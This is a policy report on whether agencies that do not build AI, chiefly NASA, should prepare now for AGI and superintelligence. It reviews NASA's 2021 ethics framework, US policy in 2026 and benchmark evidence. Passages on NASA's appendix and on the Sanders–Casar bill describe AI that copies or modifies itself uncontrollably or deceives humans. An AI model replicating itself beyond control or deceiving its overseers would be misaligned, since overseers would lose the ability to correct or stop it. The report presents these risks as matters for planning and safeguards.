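# Should government agencies that do not build AI address AGI and superintelligence now?

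## What is being asked, and of which agencies?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that clearly surpasses it. A few companies are trying to build such systems. Most government agencies are not, but space agencies, financial regulators and science funders still have to decide whether AGI and ASI fall within their responsibilities, and whether to act before experts agree that either exists.

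NASA, the US space agency, faced this question earlier than most. In a 2022 plan for the responsible use of AI, it described itself as "more of a user of AI, not an 'AI developer' per se". It had no central AI office, and most of its nearly 75 uses of AI helped staff analyse the data it collects. In December 2025, engineers at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, to plan two drives of the Perseverance rover on Mars, 210 and 246 metres long, as Buntz reported in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (2026). The engineers ran each plan through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to the rover.

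The *NASA Framework for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLarney, Gawdiak and colleagues, 2021) mostly covers existing systems, but it has an appendix on machines as capable as people, or more so. The NASA staff who wrote it said the agency was "not positioned to take on all AGI and ASI considerations alone" but had to take part in the national and global discussion. Many other public bodies now have to decide whether to address such machines too, though they could reasonably limit their rules to the tools they already have.

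### What the terms mean

McLarney and colleagues sorted AI into three levels. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, may be faster or better than people at a specific task, but it does not generalise to other tasks or grasp the wider situation. AGI matches human ability, and ASI exceeds it. These levels are hard to apply because they don't specify which tasks count, which humans set the standard or how to check whether a system meets it, and there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

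*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in current use and treats AGI as a family of related ideas. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, but does not define "most". A stricter definition compares AI with the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another, based on the psychology of intelligence testing, divides human cognition into ten domains and scores AI systems against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. Other definitions depend on whether a system can choose and pursue its own goals, carry out scientific research, automate the development of AI itself, or change the economy as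 much as the Industrial Revolution did.

A single system could pass some of these tests and fail others. Software that did most paid office work but never set itself a goal would be AGI by the economic definition and not by the one that requires autonomy. Forecasts move with the wording too. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, and for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. The RAND study itself is not quite steady on this point. Its summary glosses high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming humans at every task, and a later chapter as machines doing most professions as well as a typical person. (Language models drafted most of the study's text, which RAND's researchers then checked and revised.)

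It is also unclear what would count as the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists (probably inside the company that made it), when many people use it, and when its effects show up in productivity, employment or national security. Which of these an agency should watch for depends on its remit. A labour ministry can wait for effects on jobs, but a security agency has less time, because a dangerous capability can do harm before the product is widely available and may appear in a system that doesn't meet any definition of AGI.

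The choice of definition also affects the advice officials receive. In policy wargames in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, according to Sarma and colleagues. NASA's use of the terms has also changed. In 2024 a NASA spokeswoman told reporters that the terms AGI and ASI "could now be viewed as generative AI", according to FedScoop's *NASA appears to step back from the term ‘artificial general intelligence’*. Generative AI is technology that produces text or images, whereas AGI and ASI are levels of ability, so treating the terms as interchangeable leaves out how capable a system is.

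In US government documents, "Super Intelligence" now means exactly what US law already called AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the new term as a better description of what the technology can do. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the definition, which relies on the existing statute. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so a program that sorts satellite images would qualify as SI.

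"Superintelligence" was already a technical term, and Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with it. Statutes and older documents keep the old wording. The order also called for a proposed legal definition of SI within 60 days, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so the official meaning may change again. For now, "SI" in a recent federal document can be read as "AI" and is not evidence that its author had ASI in mind.

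### Which agencies are in question

A non-developer agency is a public body whose main work is not building advanced AI models, though it may use, buy, test, regulate or fund them. Frontier developers are the companies and laboratories that train the most capable models. Almost all government agencies are non-developers, and they deal with AI in very different ways.

| Relation to AI | Example | Main means of influence |
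|---|---|---|
| User and buyer | NASA | Contract terms, conditions of use |
| Sector regulator | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Rules and inspections within one industry |
| Testing and standards body | UK AI Security Institute | Model tests, technical guidance |
| Research funder | US National Science Foundation | Grants |
| Law enforcer | US Federal Trade Commission | Investigations and lawsuits under existing law |
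| Foresight unit | Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Scenarios and advice to the rest of government |
| Coordinating office | White House "Super Intelligence Force" | Bringing other agencies together |

An agency can appear in several rows. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary standards for AI, and Sarma and colleagues also count it among the government funders that could pay for more independent testing of models. Nearly every agency is also a user of AI.

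An agency's relation to AI largely determines what it knows and what it can do. For example, some agencies buy AI. The Trump administration opened America.gov, a portal where people can ask about government services in plain language, on the same day as the renaming order. According to MeriTalk, the portal runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and the administration expects to add passport renewal and Medicare enrolment. An office that buys at this scale can put conditions in the contract and will find out where the models fail, but it has no say over what the suppliers train next.

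Sector regulators can compel action only within their sectors. The SEC, for example, can police what listed companies tell investors about AI but cannot tell a laboratory how to train a model. The Federal Trade Commission enforces general laws on unfair business conduct and competition, usually after something has gone wrong. Of the agencies in the table, testing bodies see frontier models most closely, but they often have no power to stop a release. Funders influence which research gets done. Sarma and colleagues name the National Science Foundation, DARPA (defence research) and IARPA (intelligence research) as well placed to fund better forecasting methods.

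Foresight units can only advise, so their influence depends on who listens. A coordinating office's influence depends on the rank of its members. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October 2026 includes very senior officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

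Some agencies only partly fit the definition. A defence department funds AI research and adapts commercial systems to military use, but it buys most of its frontier models from private companies. It is in roughly the same position as NASA when it uses those models, but it is closer to a developer, and has a developer's responsibilities, when it designs and pays for a system itself. The US Department of Energy has also become more like a developer since Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to build AI for scientific research, by executive order on November 24, 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order: Launching the Genesis Mission*).

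Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence that would write safety rules and approve models before their release, as reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would work only on AI but would not build it, so it would still be a non-developer agency. The arguments about whether to act early apply to it too, though it would have little basis for arguing that AI lies outside its mission, as a space agency might.

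### What "address now" can mean

People who want agencies to "address AGI now" may mean that agencies should study and plan, set non-binding norms, or make binding rules. These activities differ a good deal in cost and in whom they oblige to act.

Studying and planning place no obligations on anyone outside the agency. Sarma and colleagues recommend that agencies add AI scenarios, including ones in which AGI comes soon, to the contingencies they already plan for. They compare this to planning for a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners do without first agreeing on how likely the crisis is. They deliberately do not say which policies should follow.

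A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, such as queuing at a bus stop, whether or not it is written into law. Governments and professional bodies often write their expectations down as principles, guidelines or standards, and lawyers call such texts soft law when no court can enforce them directly. NASA's framework is an example. In it, McLarney and colleagues explain that "must" marks a strong recommendation and that they reserve "shall" for formal policy. Readers who miss this explanation could mistake dozens of recommendations for commands.

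Soft law can gain force in other ways. NIST's standards are voluntary, but a court can enforce a contract that requires a company to follow one. McLarney and colleagues made a milder proposal that NASA add its principles to its existing software and project reviews. Their questions for project teams include whether anyone has considered the principles before buying an AI system. That question would affect suppliers even though the framework does not bind them.

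Binding rules carry legal consequences, and agencies must follow a procedure to make them. For example, in November 2026 Trump announced that the SEC would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The commission's staff could issue guidance and question companies that used another word in their filings, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). But a legal requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, with an analysis of costs and benefits, and could face a challenge on free-speech grounds. An SEC rule on how companies disclose the risks of advanced AI would also require rulemaking.

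The Sanders–Casar bill is a much larger example. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and pause the development of advanced AI until the new department had issued safety rules. The dispute over definitions matters most in a bill like this, because courts, unlike planners, cannot work with a vague idea of ASI. The bill partly avoids this problem by listing "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Officials could test for these more easily than for superintelligence, but the ban could then reach systems far less capable than ASI.

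Most agencies that do not build AI have no authority to make a rule of this kind. NASA, for example, can issue directives to its own staff and put terms in its contracts, but it cannot forbid a company from training a model. NASA's practical options are therefore planning, contributing to norms, and adopting binding rules for itself.

Someone can consistently favour study and oppose rules. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he did not endorse their ban and asked for a more measured approach. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) summarises a September 2026 speech to the UN Security Council in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, discussed American work on testing and evaluating models and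 argued against new international governance structures.

The administration had already combined preparing for AI's risks with declining to regulate the technology. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, Trump refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The same order directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those risks are not specific to AGI, so the order is only weak evidence of the administration's view on AGI.

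Casar, by contrast, told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments, with each company judging its own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". By that standard, an agency that had written scenarios and published principles would still have the main part of its job to do.

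## What did NASA propose in 2021, and what came of it?

NASA is one of the few agencies whose early writing about AGI can be checked against later events. It published its framework in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT's public release. NASA has since done a good deal to govern its own use of AI, but little of that work deals with AGI or ASI.

### How NASA wrote the framework

The framework came out of a wider effort to modernise NASA's use of data and computing. A study that NASA commissioned in 2018 recommended AI as one of six foundations for that effort. In April 2020 the agency created the post of AI and machine learning lead, and the person who held it later helped write the framework, according to *NASA's Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2023), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General.

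NASA's chief information officer asked for guidelines because staff were already using AI widely. A 2019 poll found more than a hundred applications over the previous three years, with hundreds more planned. McLarney and colleagues, a team of 19 from headquarters and field centres, began by comparing principles that other organisations had written. They looked most closely at those of the Defense Department's innovation board, the research firm Gartner and a council of government and industry technologists, and found that all three sets covered roughly the same topics. The team started with Gartner's five principles, because they fitted NASA's needs and did not overlap with one another, and added a sixth on scientific method.

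| Principle | Example of what staff should do |
|---|---|
| Fair | Check data for bias, and help people whose work an AI system displaces to find new roles |
| Explainable and transparent | Keep logs, so that investigators can trace an AI system's decisions after an accident |
| Accountable | Make clear who is responsible for each system, and enter it in a registry |
| Secure and safe | Protect systems from hijacking, and build in a way to shut them down |
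| Human-centric and societally beneficial | Give people control at the points where critical decisions fall |
| Scientifically and technically robust | Test systems, document them and submit them to peer review |

The team did not always keep to its own distinction between "must" and "shall". For example, it wrote that learning systems "shall" undergo regular audits and notify their operators when they revise what they have learned. Neither word was binding, because NASA published the text as a technical memorandum, a format it uses for preliminary or specialised findings.

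Almost all of the framework concerns narrow AI. McLarney and colleagues said that only a "small fraction" would look further ahead. Most of that is in Appendix D, which has about three pages of text and a table in a document of 30 numbered pages. They conceded that the appendix might seem like science fiction. The main text also has one forward-looking passage, where they wrote that people must remain in charge "at the current state of AI" but that future advances might cause NASA to reconsider.

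The team oddly defined "far-term" to include both anything ten or more years away and any jump from narrow AI to AGI or from AGI to ASI. AGI therefore counted as far-term no matter how soon it came.

### The appendix on AGI and ASI

At the start of Appendix D, McLarney and colleagues wrote that NASA should join the national and global discussion, adopt best practices early, and contribute its own findings. The agency had some experience of such work from planetary protection, the rules that keep spacecraft from carrying microbes between worlds. But the team did not name a forum for NASA to join or say which office should represent it.

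The appendix also argues that developers should embed a code of ethics in AI now, so that it is already at the core of later systems. Its reasons are that nobody can predict exactly when AI will reach or pass human ability, and that adding ethical behaviour to a system that is already very capable would be "a high-risk undertaking".

Since no one knows when AGI will arrive, it is reasonable to consider planning only for a late date a gamble. It is less clear that embedding ethics in present systems would help. That would work only if something carried over from today's systems to the first AGI, and McLarney and colleagues themselves expected relatively few early systems to develop that far. One of NASA's AI projects, for example, looks for signs of hailstorms in satellite images, and it will not become a superintelligence however carefully its designers treat ethics. Methods of training and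 testing might carry over, and so might the habits of the people who use them, but that supports research and training more than putting a moral code into each system.

Another problem is which ethics to embed. McLarney and colleagues opened the framework with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being. They pointed out that a robot giving a vaccine would break this law, because the needle injures the skin. A usable rule has to weigh small harms against larger benefits, and people disagree about how to do that. The appendix describes a perfect moral code as still "elusive". NASA was recommending that developers build in a moral code early, when nobody yet knew how to write one, though an imperfect code may well be better than none.

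The advice on when to take more care is more practical. McLarney and colleagues reasoned as follows:

- A larger system is more likely to contain flaws.
- When developers connect many similar systems, a flaw in one can spread to the rest, and the whole network can become unstable in ways that no single system would.
- Connecting different kinds of system also calls for care, because of the risk of runaway behaviour.
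- A system on which lives depend needs safety mechanisms beyond those that are enough in a laboratory.
- A system that can copy itself needs "damping mechanisms", meaning limits that slow or stop the copying. Without them even a well-intentioned program could flood the world's networks and block normal traffic.
- Such limits matter even more if the copies can also change themselves. In the worst case they could use up all the electric and electronic capacity on Earth.

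The team did not estimate how likely any of this was or describe how a damping mechanism would work. Still, a considerable advantage of the list is that an engineer can check whether a program has network access, or permission to start new copies of itself, without first deciding whether it is AGI.

McLarney and colleagues also wanted people to treat increasingly complex AI with respect. They warned that sentient and very capable systems might one day resent how people had treated their predecessors. They also argued, on moral grounds, that people should not repeat with machines their long history of mistreating each other. They accepted that many early systems are just tools, but asked staff to watch for the point at which fair treatment might become an issue. They asked what people would owe to a "senile", or malfunctioning, AI if AIs had rights. They left questions of citizenship and personhood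 to others.

The moral reason depends on whether a system can be harmed, and the prudential one on whether a later system would care what happened to earlier ones. The team offered no test for either. Its glossary defines a sentient AI as one that is self-aware and can sense and interact with the world. A Mars rover already senses its surroundings and acts on them, so under this definition only self-awareness would separate it from a sentient AI, and the glossary gives no way to detect that.

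Another passage in the appendix is about whether people might merge with machines. Astronauts on very long flights might need AI built into their bodies to survive, and the changes could make it harder for them to live on Earth again. This prospect is remote, but it is the part of the appendix closest to NASA's mission, since few other agencies would have reason to study it.

The appendix ends with a table that classifies systems by capability (narrow AI, AGI or ASI) and by whether they are physically isolated or on a network. Developers can use it as a starting point for deciding how much care a system needs, on the principle that care should increase with both capability and connectivity. A narrow image classifier on a computer with no outside connection is at one extreme, and a networked superintelligence is at the other.

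McLarney and colleagues recognised that the table was crude. AI systems can be more or less connected, and several linked to each other inside an isolated building may pose less of a threat than one on the open internet. They suggested that developers could also restrict a system's ability to copy itself, create other AI systems, or acquire more computing power. They expected later work to revise the scheme.

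### What NASA did afterwards

The team recommended starting some of this later work soon. It said NASA should run a follow-on effort on AGI and ASI "in conjunction with other leading federal, industry, and academic organizations". It also recommended that NASA turn the framework into formal policy, create a registry of its AI systems, and set up an advisory group that would include a philosopher, a futurist, a librarian and people from outside the agency. Only the formal policy had a target date, early 2022.

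NASA does not appear to have published any work from the follow-on effort. The closest thing to it was probably a May 2022 workshop with the chipmaker Intel and an organisation called AIEthics.World, described in *Event Report for The Ethical Artificial Intelligence Quantification Workshop* (McLarney, Bailey and colleagues, 2022). The workshop brought a federal agency together with a company, as the framework had recommended, but it was about how to measure the ethics of AI. NASA staff and contractors also used the framework for training. Morales Mojica, Robinson and McLarney drew on it for a game that uses storytelling to help players think about how a technology may affect different people.

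Other people in and around government were also interested in AGI. *From Ethics to Operations* (2022), a report on federal AI policy, has a section on it. The report came from ATARC, a non-profit that brings officials and companies together. Whether or not NASA contributed, a section in a general report is much less than the joint effort envisioned in the framework.

In 2024 FedScoop used a public records request to obtain an email about NASA's interest in AGI, then asked the agency what had become of the work. Jennifer Dooren, the deputy news chief, gave the reply that likened both terms to generative AI, and mentioned a new working group on ethical AI. NASA's turn to generative AI is understandable, since it had by then become the pressing issue for most agencies. But guidance on chatbots does not cover what an agency should do about systems that copy themselves, and Dooren named nobody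 who was still working on that.

NASA's formal policy already followed a different set of principles, the nine that an executive order of December 2020 had set for federal use of AI. They included that AI use be lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored. NASA adopted all nine in its 2022 plan, which did not mention AGI, ASI or the agency's own framework by name. Because NASA saw itself more as a user of AI than a developer, it concentrated on listing its AI tools, training staff and reviewing projects.

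Unlike Appendix D, the 2022 plan ties oversight to technology readiness level, NASA's scale for how close a technology is to operational use. It has NASA review the most mature projects most often, which makes sense for software that is about to fly a spacecraft. But a powerful, well-connected system in early research would get light oversight under the plan, whereas the appendix would have called for more care as soon as the system became powerful and connected.

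NASA struggled even to list its AI tools. Its Office of Inspector General found that the framework, the 2022 plan and an internal website each defined AI differently. Staff told the auditors that they had reported projects according to their own understanding of the term. The first inventory took two years to compile, and the number of entries then fell by 84 percent between March and October 2022. Officials attributed the drop to the removal of planned and proposed projects. NASA could not say how much it spent on AI because the money was part of larger project budgets. Officials said they had avoided a separate process for AI to limit bureaucracy and encourage innovation.

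This matters for AGI because rules that depend on how systems are connected are hard to apply in an agency without a reliable list of its systems. McLarney and colleagues had wanted the registry partly for this reason, since a shared flaw could otherwise create weaknesses across many systems or let them "scale uncontrollably". Even so, NASA was ahead of most of the government. By January 2023, 13 agencies had published a total of 351 AI uses on record, and NASA had published the most.

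By September 2024 NASA had a firmer structure. In a compliance plan for the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), NASA (2024) described an AI Strategy Board under the deputy administrator, a working group to advise it, and a registry to track each AI system until its retirement. The board's members are the heads of NASA's own offices and missions or their delegates, so it lacks the philosopher and the outsiders proposed in 2021. The plan gives special attention to uses of AI that could affect people's safety or rights, but it does not mention AGI or ASI.

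The same plan included a promise to publish an AI strategy by March 2025. The next administration required agencies to publish strategies by September 30, 2025, and policies on acceptable use by December 29, according to the National Law Review. A strategy would be the obvious place for NASA to return to AGI, but it is unclear whether it has.

NASA's other AI policy from this period mostly deals with everyday use. NASA lists a charter for the AI Strategy Board, dated January 28, 2025, among its directives. NASA's *Policy on Use of Authentic, Human-created and Artificial Intelligence-Generated Media* (2025) governs AI-made material in scientific publications and other public documents, and emphasizes human expertise. David Salvagnini, then the chief AI officer, spoke about AI in project management that September. His agenda in *Project Management and AI* (2025) included strategy, common myths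 and advice on getting started. NASA's *AI Inventory* shows that Kevin Murphy was acting chief AI officer by the time NASA sent OMB its list of AI uses for 2026.

New policy may also be slow. In July 2026, NASA announced in its *NODIS Library*, the agency's online collection of directives, that it was pausing most updates during a general review. Existing directives stayed in force. A month later, NASA's web page on AI ethics still presented the 2021 framework as the agency's guide. The framework therefore appears to remain NASA's main statement on AGI, more than five years after it called for regular revisions.

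### How the framework has held up

Some of the practical advice has proved relevant. McLarney and colleagues warned that suppliers were starting to put AI into ordinary products such as office software, and said buyers should consider its ethics there too. By 2024 NASA was working to approve AI upgrades to its standard office tools. In 2026 FedScoop reported that the agency was working with Microsoft and Google on AI for mission control and for cataloguing images.

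They were also right that AI would be hard to predict, as their own text shows. It lists image recognition, speech recognition and text analysis among the abilities of current AI, but not writing. Chatbots that write fluently arrived well within the near term, which the team had defined as the next one to five years and which the main text was meant to cover. NASA's chief information officer had to issue separate guidance on generative AI in May 2023. The principles on testing and responsibility still applied to these tools, which suggests that broad principles last longer than lists of abilities, though staff then need more detailed guidance to apply them.

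The concern with connection and copying has become more practical. A program such as Claude Code can write software and run it, so the permissions a user gives it matter a great deal. A simulation checked Claude Code's drive plans for the Perseverance rover, which is the kind of precaution the appendix recommended for AI outside the laboratory. The appendix probably did not prompt this check, since NASA already had decades of practice in managing risk.

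The three-level scheme has worked less well, because recent models are far better at some mental tasks than at others, so one model could fit more than one row of the table. The half of the table on connection is easier to use.

The call to treat AI with respect is harder to judge, because experts have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is sentient. Nobody can say the concern was mistaken, but the team didn't tell staff what signs to look for or what to do, and the suggestion that future systems might resent the treatment of their "ancestors" was speculation. An agency with limited time for the subject would have done better to start with replication and control, where it could at least test its own systems.

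McLarney and colleagues also wrote, under "Fair", that AI systems must support diversity and inclusion. In January 2025, after a change of administration, NASA (2025) told its grant holders to stop all diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility work that their awards required. The order covered grants and did not mention AI ethics, but it is hard to reconcile with that principle. McLarney and colleagues had foreseen that changes in law and social expectations would require updates to the framework. Norms that an agency sets for itself can help it prepare early, but a new administration can reverse the values behind them long before AGI arrives.

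The largest problem was the audience. Much of Appendix D advises people who design AI to embed ethics, limit copying, and test more as systems grow. NASA designs some AI, such as the software Perseverance uses to find a safe path across Mars, but companies train the general-purpose models that come closest to AGI. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes how leadership in AI moved from government research to private firms. NASA's *Ethical AI*, a page from the agency's science directorate, notes that NASA is adopting much of the AI that others develop.

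Companies also build in ethics differently from how the appendix imagined. They usually train a language model on a large body of text first, then train it further to follow rules of conduct. In a sense they add the ethics afterward, though they do so before release and again with each new model. This doesn't show whether the method will work for systems more capable than people, which was McLarney and colleagues' concern. But it does mean that companies make the important decisions at a stage of training where NASA is not present.

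There is little sign that the framework influenced how companies made those decisions. NASA's clearest contact with industry on the subject was the 2022 workshop involving Intel, which mainly makes chips. The agency has since joined the Genesis Mission, the government's AI-for-science programme, which NASA says has expanded to more than 15 federal agencies. This gives it regular contact with other agencies that use advanced AI, but the programme aims to speed up discovery, not set norms for AGI.

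NASA has some influence as a buyer. Since September 30, 2025, new federal solicitations for AI have had to follow an OMB memorandum on contract terms. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, specify who owns the intellectual property, and let agencies move their data elsewhere. These terms protect the government as a customer but do not cover how a company trains a model to behave.

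NASA could ask suppliers for more, such as evidence of how a model acts when it has network access or the means to copy itself. A supplier might agree in order to win the contract, especially if other agencies asked for the same. If it refused, NASA could buy another product or do without, but the supplier could go on training the model as before.

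## Is it still early, given how far AI has come?

NASA's team classed AGI as far-term in 2021. By September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said it had arrived, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had said "I do think we're there". They were talking about GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had just released. Neither man defined AGI or named a test for it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). If they are right, an agency that starts work on norms now is too late to act before AGI arrives. They are probably wrong that AI matches human ability in general, but it already does better than most people, and sometimes better than experts, at a growing number of tasks.

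### What the tests show

One result behind the claims about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, because the testers ran it with two different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and its task.

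The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so Astra can reuse earlier work. These features made far more difference than extra reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

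Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison, which the outlet had also published. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent, still an eightfold gain.

Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here.

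Even so, ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover only a small part of that, and they have fixed rules and definite endings, which most real work lacks. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra has not done.

AI models are nearing the maximum scores on mathematics tests. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a collection of difficult problems, and says the test can't measure anything higher. Researchers call such a test saturated. It can't show how much better the next model is, or how far the current one falls short of people at work the test doesn't cover. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and that test questions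 sometimes leak into training data.

An unsolved problem avoids both difficulties. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. The next day, two organisations that support Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof of the classical hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their certificate did not cover the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved. The formal proof is about 17 million lines long, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it.

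Alpöge supplied some of the main ideas. He began with a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, and found a chain of transformations to replace a technique that does not work for whole numbers. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is therefore good evidence that Claude is exceptionally able at one kind of work when a specialist chooses the direction.

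Elon Musk suggested that superintelligence had arrived, but he named no model and offered no specific evidence. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun's example is partly about physical skill, so it counts most against claims that AI has reached AGI when AGI is defined to include physical work.

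The claim that AGI has arrived looks more plausible under a narrower definition. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of jobs. When he asked it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI, because it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. He concedes that his definition leaves out most jobs, since computer work is only part of them.

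### How much AI can do alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure their ability on a single scale. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the professionals take. The model usually works several times faster than they do.

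This horizon doubled about every four months on METR's original chart. At an 80 percent success rate, it grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, as the technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizon estimates. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied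 the assumptions about human working times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results that METR published on November 20, after adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models kept improving where a computer can check the answer but were weaker where the work takes judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of what officials do, such as deciding whether a rule treats people fairly,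 also has no answer that a computer can check.

AI research involves both kinds of work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents succeed at its own research tasks:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
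| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The agents are improving fast, but people remain central to the work. In OpenAI's data up to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Naam argues that such figures discredit the popular charts. He calculates that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80 percent success rate. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. METR had expected some gap, perhaps up to tenfold, because experts in a particular field often work much faster than the generally skilled people it hires.

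Naam is right that the benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, but his result depends heavily on the success rate he chose. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so at 50 percent success their horizon is probably closer to two hours than to 16 minutes. An agency could use a tool that fails half the time if its staff can easily check the results. It would need a much higher success rate before letting the same tool pay benefits.

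AI may already be speeding up the development of better AI at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the speed-up by October 2026 to AI. Human researchers still controlled the process, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but Anthropic's models have not improved 12 times as fast.

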